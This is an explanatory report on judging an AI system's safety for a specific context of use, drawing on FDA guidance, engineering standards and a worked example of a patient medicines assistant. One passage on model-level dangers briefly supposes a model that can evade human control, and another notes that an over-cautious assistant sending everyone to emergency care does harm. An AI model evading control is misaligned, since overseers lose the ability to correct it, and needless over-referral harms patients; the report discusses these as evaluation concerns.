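# Evaluating an AI system's safety for a specific context of use

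## What a context of use is and why safety depends on it

An AI system's context of use is its stated role and scope: what it does, for whom, in what setting, and how people use its output. Evaluating safety for a specific context of use means gathering evidence about harm under those conditions and limiting the conclusion to them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has applied this approach to laboratory measures, to computer simulations and, in a January 2025 draft, to AI models that support decisions about drugs. The alternative is general evaluation, in which a developer or outside tester tests a model on many kinds of tasks and offers the results as a guide to any use.

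A hospital might use a language model to draft consultation notes. The doctor who saw the patient reads, corrects and signs each draft. The same model might also run behind a public website, where patients type in symptoms and ask how much of a medicine to take. Nobody checks those answers before the patients act on them.

Suppose that one output in 200 contains a dangerous dosing error in both settings. The doctor misses 5% of these errors, while the patient, who has no training, acts on 90% of them. The failure rate, meaning the share of uses that end in the harm in question, is then 1/200 × 0.05, or 1 in 4,000, at the hospital and 1/200 × 0.90, or about 1 in 220, on the website. The website's rate is 18 times the hospital's, although the model is identical. The website's error rate could also be higher than the hospital's, because patients may leave out facts that a doctor would record.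 If vaguer questions raise it to 1 in 50, about 1 use in 56 ends in harm, which is 72 times the hospital's rate.

The probability that a use in context C ends in harm is F(C) = Σ p(x | C) · h(x, C), where p(x | C) is the probability that situation x arises in that context, h(x, C) is the probability that the situation ends in harm, and the sum runs over all situations. The model, the reader, the interface and any safeguards around the model all affect h, while p depends mostly on who uses the system and what they ask. A single verdict on the model, such as "fewer than one harmful dose in 1,000 uses", would be true at the hospital but false on the website.

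### Terms

In this report, a model is the trained network alone, without the product built around it. Users interact with a system, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, data sources, filters and interface. The hospital's note-taker and the public website are two systems built on the same model. A general-purpose model is one that can support many systems, for uses its developer may not know about.

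A safety claim is a statement that harm of a named kind stays below a stated level under stated conditions. "The model is safe" is not a safety claim in this sense because it specifies no harm, level or conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as 1,000 medical exam questions, with a scoring rule. Developers use benchmarks to compare models. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a test score. A high score on the exam questions may be good evidence that a model knows more pharmacology than its predecessor, but poor evidence that patients who follow its advice will not be harmed. A system is fit for purpose if enough evidence supports it for one stated context of use, with no claim about others.

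### Origins in usability, drug development and simulation

The phrase "context of use" was used early on in ergonomics. In 1998 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 9241-11, part 11 of *Ergonomic requirements for office work with visual display terminals (VDTs)*. It defined usability as how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach particular goals in a particular context of use. The context consisted of the users, their tasks, their equipment and their physical and social environments. By this definition, a word processor's measured usability can change without any change to the product, for example if the typists are better trained or the office is better lit.

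ISO also warned against generalising a measurement to a context with significantly different users, tasks or environments, and noted that short measurement periods can miss infrequent events. Both warnings apply to AI almost unchanged. For a general-purpose product, ISO advised measuring in several representative contexts, while acknowledging that these would be only some of the possible ones.

Later standards brought usability closer to safety. ISO (2018) treats usability as an outcome of use, and its contents list, as published by the German standards body DIN, includes an entry for avoidance of harm from use. A separate standard on describing the context of use, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2014), covers other stakeholder groups as well as users. This addition is important for safety because a product can harm people who never use it.

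Drug regulation uses a similar idea. A company that develops a drug may rely on a biomarker, a measurable sign of a biological state, such as the level of a protein in the blood. The FDA can "qualify" a biomarker or another drug development tool for a stated context of use, and developers can then rely on it in that context without having to justify it again. A protein that helps to select patients for a trial is not automatically an acceptable measure of whether the treatment works. AI tools can be qualified too. One example is AIM-NASH, which helps to read liver biopsies. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, notes in its discussion of the qualification that pathologists remain responsible for the final interpretation, and this responsibility is part of the context of use.

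Laboratory scientists use a related term, "fit-for-purpose validation", for matching how rigorously they validate an assay to how they will use its results. An exploratory measurement needs less validation than one used to set a patient's dose.

The argument is at least four decades old among people who build simulations. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, objected to "absolute" measures of adequacy, such as the correlation between simulated and historical values, because they ignore the context in which someone will use the model. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) later turned the contextual view into a procedure for medical devices, the V&V 40 standard. An engineer using a physics-based model, such as a model of the stresses in an implant, states the question the model will help answer, then the context of use, and then the risk a wrong answer would pose. These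 determine the amount of testing.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

The agency carried this scheme over to AI in the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The guidance concerns AI models that produce information to support regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Its central term is credibility, which means trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, based on evidence. The seven steps are as follows:

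1. Define the question of interest, i.e., the decision or concern that the model will address.
2. Define the context of use for the model.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the credibility of the model's output in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and discuss any deviations from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The FDA credits V&V 40 with the key concepts behind the first three steps. Step 4 has to go further because it calls for information on training data and the independence of test data, which V&V 40 did not have to cover in this form for physics-based models.

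The FDA illustrates the opening steps with a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for observation for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor (the company responsible for the trial) now wants to send low-risk participants home, so the question of interest is which participants are low-risk. The model's role is to sort people into low-risk and high-risk groups using their baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Its scope is that its output is the only basis for the decision. In another FDA example, a model judges from images whether vials of Drug B contain the right volume, but staff also independently measure a sample from each batch before release. If the manufacturer dropped that measurement, the context of use would change, and so would the evidence needed to support using the model, even though the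 model and its accuracy would stay the same.

At step 3, the FDA uses "model risk" to mean the possibility that an output leads to a wrong decision and then to harm. The agency describes this as "not risk intrinsic to the model". The remedies at step 7 reflect this, since some of them don't change the model. A sponsor whose evidence falls short may change the model or test it more rigorously, but it may also bring other evidence into the decision, add controls or revise the context of use.

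The FDA's definition is narrower than ISO's in that it covers the model's role and scope but leaves users and surroundings largely implicit. That works when a sponsor knows who will run the model and in which trial. For a product that strangers use at home, the context-of-use statement must also describe the users and surroundings.

The guidance is also not binding. In June 2026, the FDA's web page still marked it as a draft, "Not for implementation", and no final version appears to have followed. It excludes drug discovery and internal tasks such as writing a submission, and it would not cover the hospital's note-taker or the public website. Anyone who applies the seven steps to a chatbot is therefore using the method outside its intended scope, without FDA reviewers to question the result.

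Drug developers make considerable use of AI, but that use is hard to study from outside. When the FDA issued its draft guidance, it cited more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016. RAPS's later article *FDA officials discuss trends in AI, RWE in submissions* put the number at 1,000. In that article, an FDA official said that some of the information is confidential and that industry wanted practical examples. Tala Fakhouri, who worked on the draft at the FDA and has since moved to industry, also asked for practical examples in an interview with Trang (2026), *A former AI regulator, now in industry, says biopharma is reading FDA's guidance wrong*. According to Fakhouri, the agency meant the guidance to be flexible, but companies interpret it as conservatively as they can. Some try to validate generative AI under software rules last updated in 2002, although its output can vary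 from one run to the next. Part of this difficulty arguably comes from the approach itself, since a regulator that ties evidence to context cannot also publish one list of tests that will always suffice.

It is unclear when greater certainty will come. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had raised doubts about the agency's plans, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority. The same month, the FDA's drug centre added to its agenda guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026). Newer documents may say "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", because the FDA (2026) now uses that term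 under an executive order.

### Adequacy for purpose

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker defends the contextual view, arguing that it is usually misguided to try to confirm a scientific model as such. Modellers deliberately simplify and know that some of their assumptions are false, so a good fit with past observations does not justify trust in everything else the model produces. Evidence can support the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a given purpose.

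Parker separates success on a single occasion from reliability. A model is adequate for a purpose in a context of use if people who use it in that type of context are very likely to achieve the purpose. The context consists of the users, the method they follow, and the background circumstances. The model has to suit all three, as well as the purpose and the part of the world it represents, which Parker calls the target.

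Suppose developers want a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane, to help forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center predict whether the water will exceed hazardous levels at particular places within 48 hours. A claim that the model is adequate for this purpose applies to those forecasters when they follow a particular procedure, have working computers, and work in a climate like today's. It does not automatically apply to another agency with poorer data on the storm's starting conditions.

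An accurate model can still fail if its equations are so complex that users cannot find the explanation they need in them. Forecasters can also succeed with a biased model by correcting a known bias after each run. Parker calls this a kind of holism, because whether an error in one component counts against the whole depends on what happens elsewhere. A doctor who corrects a language model's drafts plays the same role as these forecasters, so counting the model's errors is not enough to determine whether the model and doctor together are adequate.

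One objection Parker considers is that the standard is too demanding. The philosopher Joel Katzav has argued that evaluators often cannot establish whether a climate model is adequate for predicting long-term change within a set margin, and that they should ask instead whether its results are real possibilities. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and one for which adequacy is easier to establish. If evaluators are still unsure, the standard did not create their uncertainty. Another objection is that the view blames a good model for its users' failings. Parker answers that the model is judged inadequate only for the contexts in question, and that the best remedy may be to change the method rather than the model. This reply seems right for safety, because a patient who misreads an answer can be harmed even if a pharmacist would have understood it.

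A system can be adequate for its purpose and still be unsafe, because it can achieve that purpose in 99 uses out of 100 and do grave harm in the other. The certainty required also depends on the use. "Very likely" may be good enough for a forecast of wind power but far too weak for a dose of medicine. Anyone claiming that a system is safe therefore has to specify the harm, and how much of it is tolerable, separately from the purpose.

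### Safety as a property of a system in its setting

Systems engineers reach a similar conclusion from studying accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and nobody can find it by inspecting one part alone. A technician can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but whether the plant is safe depends on what the valve controls, what else can fail at the same time, and what the operators do.

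*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) applies this tradition to AI with the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it may work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so the controls include a limit on the force of contact. In a factory, it would probably endanger mainly the technicians who service it, and the best protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they begin. A force limit would do little for a technician if the robot started up during a repair. The tradition's main document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

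Engineers sometimes analyse a component apart from its use, and the car safety standard ISO 26262 provides for this. McDermid and colleagues report from experience with an electric motor that doing so is difficult. A car might have one motor per wheel or motors only at the rear, and an analysis without a known design has to cover every arrangement. This is a single case from their own practice, but the reasoning is general. Evaluation without a context is possible in principle, but it becomes harder as the range of possible uses grows.

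The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument about AI in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They focus mainly on deliberate misuse. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, can look exactly like an ordinary work email about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page or file, which the model has no access to when it writes the email. A developer who wanted a model to refuse all phishing emails would have to make it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should lie mainly outside the model, such as in email scanners, and that a safety question makes sense only once someone has specified a context.

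That conclusion is broader than the argument for it. The phishing example shows that a model often lacks the information to tell good uses from bad ones, which is a point about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument applies less strongly to other failures, and they accept that studying models makes sense where people rely too much on flawed medical or legal advice. They also grant exceptions within misuse, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They say the information needed for biological weapons is already on the internet and the hard steps are in the laboratory. That is a judgement about what AI could add in early 2024, and it can change as models improve.

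These concessions leave room for the objection that some dangers come from the model itself. If a model can give expert help with a weapon or evade human control, each system built on it may inherit the danger unless something in that system blocks it. McDermid and colleagues call work on such capabilities "upstream" safety, in contrast to the "downstream" safety of a product in its setting. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its deployment. This is a claim about where to put safeguards, so one can accept it and still measure harm in context. A stronger version of the objection is about measurement. If testers could show that a model is unable to cause a certain harm in any realistic setting, nobody would need to check each setting for that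 harm. This case for general evaluation is strongest for models that anyone can use for almost anything, and is discussed in full later, with general-purpose models.

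## Describing the context before testing

If safety depends on context, testers need a written description of the context before they can choose a test. Suppose a group of clinics wants to offer adult patients an AI assistant that answers questions about their prescribed medicines. The project team describes it in one sentence: "The assistant gives patients safe, reliable information about their medicines." One tester runs a benchmark of pharmacology exam questions. Another asks patients whether they found the answers helpful. Both tests fit the description, but neither could show that it is false.

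A description is testable if two people who read it separately would agree on whether a given conversation falls within the context and whether it ended in one of the harms that count. They should also be able to write similar sets of test questions, because the failure rate depends on how often each situation arises.

### The parts of a description

The description starts with the question or task, stated specifically enough that an answer can be wrong, such as "What should this patient do after missing a dose?" rather than "medicines". It then identifies the users and anyone else the system can affect, such as the baby of a breastfeeding patient. It also covers the inputs, including what people type, any records the system reads, and the usual defects in both, such as missing facts. Finally, it describes the setting, including where and when people use the system and who else is there to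 help.

Teams tend to describe the system's configuration in too little detail. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, and to reproduce its tools, filters, connected services and memory of earlier sessions. A tester who queries the model directly bypasses the clinics' filter for urgent symptoms, and so tests a different system from the one the clinics use.

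The description should also list excluded uses, what the system should do when someone attempts one, and the harms that matter in this context. A list of harms copied from a general test is a poor substitute, because the same fault can cause different harms in different products. The Singapore AI Safety Institute gives the example of a system that makes things up. A general-purpose model may produce a false historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and a system that can issue refunds may issue the wrong refund.

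The remaining parts of the context are how people use the output and what other evidence or human checks accompany it. The FDA's distinction between role and scope is useful here. As in the Drug A example, the role is what the output is used for, and the scope is how much the decision depends on it. This use of "scope" is slightly confusing, since many readers would take it to mean the range of patients covered. The FDA asks sponsors to describe in detail what they will model and how they will use the output, and to state whether other information, such as animal or clinical studies, will also help answer the question.

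Writing the role and the scope as separate sentences is safer because a team is then less likely to state the role and forget the scope. A human check should count as a safeguard only if it comes before the harm. Pharmacists who read a sample of last week's conversations may improve the assistant, but they cannot stop a patient from taking the wrong dose before they read the conversation.

### Finding out what belongs in it

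The project team will not know all of this from its own experience. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a procedure for gathering it. Evaluators consult the people who decide whether to deploy the system, the people who will use the evaluation's findings or have to answer for them, and those who stand to gain or lose from the choice of criteria. They hold interviews and workshops, run surveys and read internal documents. A language model can summarise policies and logs and suggest topics, but Holmes and colleagues argue that unwritten knowledge, such as workarounds and the effects of time pressure, usually has to come from the people consulted.

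The evaluators then group and filter these concerns and turn them into constructs, which are defined properties that nobody can observe directly, such as over-reliance on a tool. For each construct, they describe a "linking mechanism", a plausible route from the system's behaviour, through what people do with it, to an outcome. They also propose observable indicators. They record the results in a Context Brief, which covers the people involved, the workflow, the constraints, the decisions ahead and the main uncertainties. The brief also separates questions that testers can answer on a computer alone (in silico) from those that require watching the system in use (in situ).

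The paper's worked example is a hypothetical, publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that is hiring rail operations controllers, a safety-critical post, in 20 regions. A tool from an outside vendor ranks the applicants before interview, and HR staff can ask a chatbot about them. One concern is whether employees are relying on the tool too much and losing skills, which becomes the construct "over-reliance". The linking mechanism is that screeners who are short of time accept the top-ranked names by default. Evaluating this requires evidence that a benchmark of the model's ranking accuracy would not supply, including how often screeners override the ranking, in which direction, and whether anyone records the overrides.

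Holmes and colleagues intentionally leave the final metrics to the design of the evaluation. For a safety test, someone would still have to choose a numerical measure of over-reliance, such as the share of deliberately wrong rankings that screeners leave uncorrected, and set an acceptable limit.

The procedure is plausible but unproven, since its only demonstration is this invented case. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on internal documents that are often incomplete or out of date, and on skills that many organisations lack. In the example, the interviews are with HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. Applicants appear as an affected group at one step but are missing from the stakeholders in the sample brief. This omission, in a paper about consulting the right people, suggests that a busy project team could also overlook those its tool may harm. For the medicines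 assistant, the team should talk to patients as well as clinic managers. It might learn, for instance, that many questions come from people who look after an elderly parent.

### Boundaries for vehicles and in EU law

Engineers who build automated vehicles call their version of a context of use the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, uses the definition from SAE International, an engineering association. It defines the domain as the operating conditions that a driving system or feature is specifically designed for. These can include weather, geography, time of day and type of road. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle designed to drive only within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The international standard ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy and a format for writing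 such domains, according to its scope in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*. It is mainly for vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions. A vehicle that could drive itself anywhere would have an unlimited domain.

Besides describing the domain, manufacturers must show that the vehicle drives safely within it, detects when its conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a human driver, according to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*. If they cannot show enough safety within those conditions, they may have to restrict the domain further. Regulators are also adopting the idea. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a United Nations forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with a shared method of validation.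 Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) had noted that the draft emphasised defining the domain and required a safety case showing enough validation for the intended scope.

Like the car, the medicines assistant should be required to notice when it has left its domain and to fail safely. Noticing is harder for the assistant, because a car can sense rain and darkness and check its position on a map, while an assistant that receives only text cannot see that the person typing is 15, or that "my tablets" belong to a neighbour. Evaluators should therefore measure how reliably it detects such cases, and not assume in the description that it will.

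For the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider (in most cases the developer or seller) intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation all help to define this purpose, so an advertisement can widen the context of use. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It need not involve bad intent. For example, a mother who asks the medicines assistant about her child's dose is misusing it in this sense.

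Evaluators still have to account for such misuse, even though it lies outside the intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers of high-risk systems will have to evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

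A description of the medicines assistant needs both the vehicle approach and the EU approach. The vehicle approach is strong on physical conditions and on what the system does at the edge of its domain, while the EU approach better captures how people behave and what the provider has led them to expect.

### A testable description of the medicines assistant

The team could replace its one sentence with the following.

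| Part | Description | Test it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer questions about taking, storing and combining medicines, missed doses and side effects | Draw questions of all five types from the clinics' past calls and messages |
| Users and people affected | Patients aged 18 or over with a current prescription from the clinics, and adults who care for them; some read poorly | Include carers and poor readers among the test users |
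| Inputs | Typed questions in English or Spanish, often vague; the clinics' list of the patient's medicines, which may be out of date | Use vague and misspelt questions in both languages, some with an outdated list |
| Setting | The clinics' phone app, at home, at any hour, with no staff present | Run whole conversations in the app, some of them when the pharmacist phone line is closed |
| Configuration | One fixed version of the model, its instructions, the library of medicine leaflets and the urgent-symptom filter; no memory of past conversations | Test this version with everything connected, then with the leaflet library offline |
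| Use of the output | Role: tell patients how to use medicines they already have. Scope: patients may act on the answer alone | Find out what patients would do after reading the answer, as well as whether it is correct |
| Other evidence and human checks | The leaflet in the box; a pharmacist phone line by day; pharmacists' review of 200 conversations a week, after the event | Count how many patients consult the leaflet or the pharmacist before acting; give no credit for the later review |
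| Excluded uses | Diagnosis, children's medicines, overdoses, and advice to start or stop a medicine or change its dose; the assistant declines and refers the user to a pharmacist, doctor or emergency service | Ask for each of these, openly and indirectly, and check the referral |
| Harms that count | Hospital treatment, lasting injury or death after a wrong dose, a dangerous combination, stopping a needed medicine or a delay in urgent care | Have clinicians judge whether acting on each answer could lead to one of these |

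A patient on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, might ask an AI assistant, "Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" without mentioning the warfarin. Ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin, so a safe answer depends on whether the assistant reads the patient's medicines list, whether the list is current, and whether the patient understands the warning. An exam question that names both drugs would not test any of these conditions.

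Unlike the one-sentence description, the fuller one also gives testers a basis for choosing the mix of test questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends mapping the categories of use before choosing cases from each. Five types of question, two languages, two kinds of user (patient or carer) and two levels of complexity (one medicine or several) make 40 groups. With 25 questions in each group, the test has 1,000 questions, and the testers can weight each group's results by its share of real use. They would test excluded uses separately.

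### Too narrow, too broad or evasive

A precise description can be so narrow that most real uses fall outside it. Suppose the team limits its claim to patients who ask about their own medicines, take only one, write in English, use full sentences and have an up-to-date list. If each condition holds for 80% of uses, independently of the others, all five hold for only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the failure rate is 1 in 2,000 inside the description and 1 in 200 outside it, the overall rate is roughly 1 in 285. The claim of 1 in 2,000 would be true for the uses described, but it would mislead anyone who took it to cover the whole product.

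Restricting a vehicle's domain makes it safer if the vehicle then refuses to drive outside that domain. The comparison fails for an assistant that still answers everyone, because restricting its description doesn't change what it does. The team should either build the limit into the system and test that it works, or treat use beyond the limit as foreseeable and measure the harm there too.

A description can also be too broad to test. If the assistant is for "anyone with a health question", the list of categories has no natural end. Two competent testers could choose entirely different questions, get different failure rates, and be unable to tell whose sample was more representative. Breadth may also have legal consequences. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) proposes treating a system presented as broadly applicable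 as high-risk, particularly where high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable, unless the provider consistently limits its application or excludes those uses. The guidelines would not be binding if adopted.

Some descriptions are deliberately vague or restrictive to avoid scrutiny. A company might write "for general information only, not medical advice" in its terms of service while its advertisement shows a patient asking whether to take a second tablet. Under the European Commission's draft, an exclusion in the terms does not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote the excluded use, and any limits must be clear and consistent across all materials.

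A company that exaggerates its human checks is harder to catch. It might write that "pharmacists oversee the assistant's answers" when patients hold 10,000 conversations a week and pharmacists read only 200 of them (2%), all after the patient has seen the answers. A reviewer can find this out by asking how many answers a pharmacist reads before the patient does.

Providers usually write these descriptions themselves. Under the EU draft, they also make the first assessment of whether their system is high-risk, subject to supervision by the authorities. A simple safeguard is to date and finalize the description before testing begins. Otherwise, a team that finds failures among Spanish-speaking carers, for example, can remove those carers from the context of use and report a better result. If the team has good reason to change the description, it should publish both versions and the failures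 that prompted the change.

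## How the stakes determine the evidence required

With a finished description, the clinics' project team knows what to test but not how much testing is enough. Fifty trial conversations might be enough for an assistant that gives opening hours, but far too few for one that advises patients on warfarin. Regulators and engineers decide by asking what happens when the system is wrong. They may sort uses into grades, such as low, medium and high risk, or set a target failure rate and calculate how many tests they need to show that the system meets it.

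### The FDA's risk matrix

In its draft guidance on AI for drug decisions, the FDA asks sponsors to rate model risk on two scales. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the decision relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong. Sponsors rate the two independently and combine them in a matrix, where a higher rating on either scale means higher model risk.

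For Drug A, the one with the life-threatening reaction, the model's output alone determines who goes home after a dose, so its influence is high. A participant it wrongly labels low-risk could have the reaction at home, without proper treatment, so the consequence is also high, which makes the model risk high.

Drug B is an injectable sold in multidose vials. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, because staff might be unable to draw the labelled amount or might pool several vials for one dose. The FDA therefore also rates this decision consequence as high. But the manufacturer also checks a sample from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the model risk medium.

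Decision consequence depends on the question, not on how anyone uses the model. A sponsor cannot lower it by adding a human check, because the check already counts under model influence and would be credited twice. The FDA recommends that sponsors consider both how likely and how severe the harm is.

The low rating for influence in the Drug B example is open to question because sampling catches widespread faults much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose staff measure 20 vials from each batch (the FDA gives no figure). If a filling nozzle drifts and underfills a quarter of the vials, the sample will include at least one bad vial 99.7% of the time, so the AI model's influence is low. If the fault affects one vial in 1,000, the sample will include a bad vial only 2% of the time, so the model is almost the only safeguard and its influence is high.

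As model risk rises, the FDA expects stricter performance criteria, more oversight, stronger measures to reduce risk and fuller documentation. For some low-risk models, it may request only minimal information about the model, its training data and its evaluation. For high-risk models, it may request all the information on its list and more. The list includes a confidence interval for every performance estimate.

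The guidance does not specify how much evidence each level of model risk requires. Its two invented examples end once the model risk is known, because the appropriate activities may depend on details of a development programme that such examples cannot capture. The sponsor of Drug A can work out that it needs stronger evidence than the maker of Drug B, but not how accurate its model must be or how many patients to include in the test.

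### Grading rigour factor by factor

ASME's V&V 40 (2018), the engineering standard behind the FDA's first three steps, is more specific about rigour. It divides the credibility of a simulation into 13 factors, which cover the software and its calculations, the comparison with physical experiments, and applicability. The two applicability factors are how relevant the measured quantities and the validation tests are to the context of use.

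For each factor, engineers write a scale of increasing rigour and choose a goal on it that suits the model risk. In the standard's example for the number of test samples, the lowest grade is a single sample, the next is several samples but too few to support statistical conclusions, and the highest is a statistically relevant number. For comparing the simulation with the experiment, the lowest grade is judging the match by eye. The next is calculating the difference, and higher grades also require accounting for the uncertainty in one or both results.

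Separate scales make it harder to overlook a weakness in the evidence because of its strengths. If engineers test 50 samples of an implant, but under loads that no patient would put on it, they earn a top grade for sample size and a poor one for applicability. A single overall grade could average the two into an acceptable one. Choosing the goals still requires judgement, however, so two competent teams could agree that a model is medium risk and set different goals for it.

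In its AI guidance, the FDA lists activities instead of using these scales, and asks sponsors to make the activities proportionate to the risk. A team testing a chatbot could write its own scales. The most important factors would probably be the choice of questions, the system version, the grading and the evidence about what users do next.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) sets out a scheme for products closer to the medicines assistant. It is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance, and the agency states that it does not convey even proposed expectations about evidence. Firm policy may be a long way off. The FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases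 Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The paper grades each function of a device on two axes. The first is what the function does and how independently. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from another law firm, lists its four positions:

- Information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease.
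- Information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- Action under a health professional's supervision.
- Fully autonomous action, such as prescribing a medicine without a professional's involvement.

The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, reproduces several of the examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin, ranks high, although, like the hydrocortisone suggestion, it only provides information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment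 for a stroke.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the same output may also carry a different risk for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist. A measurement that doesn't direct anyone to act can still be dangerous if its users cannot tell when it is wrong. According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" to an output does not make it less directive in the FDA's view. The agency is also considering whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction. An assistant so cautious that it sends everyone to the emergency department also does harm.

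In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), device regulation specialist Adrienne Lenz compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Lenz reasons that more autonomy means less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. This is a fair approximation, but autonomy is not a probability. An autonomous function that errs once in a million uses may well be safer than an informational one that errs once in a hundred. The autonomy axis also differs from the FDA's earlier "model influence" in that it accounts for a supervising doctor but has no obvious place for a patient's own call to a pharmacist.

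Covington mainly objects that the paper does not state what level of scrutiny to expect in each region of the chart. The FDA says the evidence could scale with the risk, and the paper describes several kinds of test, but developers cannot look up what their own product would need. Covington also finds it unclear how the chart relates to the three legal classes of medical device. Wilson Sonsini considers the absence of binding evidence requirements deliberate, and the paper does ask the public how to choose sample sizes. Lenz raises the more basic problem that acceptance criteria should come from a device's design requirements, but the paper does not discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary.

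Manufacturers have few precedents to copy in the meantime. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics points to one clearance, that of UpDoc in December 2025. UpDoc's language model conducts a conversation around a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision, which keeps the model's influence low.

Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent comments to the FDA. RAPS's *GenAI* reported more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supported the two axes but argued that neither manufacturers nor reviewers could place a device on them consistently. It asked for objective criteria and worked examples from different fields of medicine. It also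 warned that abrupt jumps in requirements would tempt manufacturers to base their designs on the boundaries rather than on the risk.

Those two requests are hard to satisfy together, because a clear criterion will treat some similar devices differently. The Chamber also asked the FDA not to presume that a function is riskier because patients use it. In its view, the risk depends on how the output leads to clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output first. This is a good test, but it does little to reassure the clinics, whose patients may act before anyone else has seen the answer.

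Doctors' comments dealt more with who should produce the evidence. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Developers can reasonably take that responsibility for the system itself, but they cannot know how many of a clinic's patients phone a pharmacist before taking a tablet, and that number could change the grade. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight, which leaves open how much evidence each level of risk requires.

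### From a grade to a failure rate

Engineers who design protective equipment for industry have long defined safety grades numerically. IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard, covers electronic systems with a safety function, such as closing a valve before a tank bursts. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted failure rates.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of dangerous failure each time the function is needed (at most once a year) | Chance of dangerous failure per hour (functions needed more often, or continuously) |
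|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

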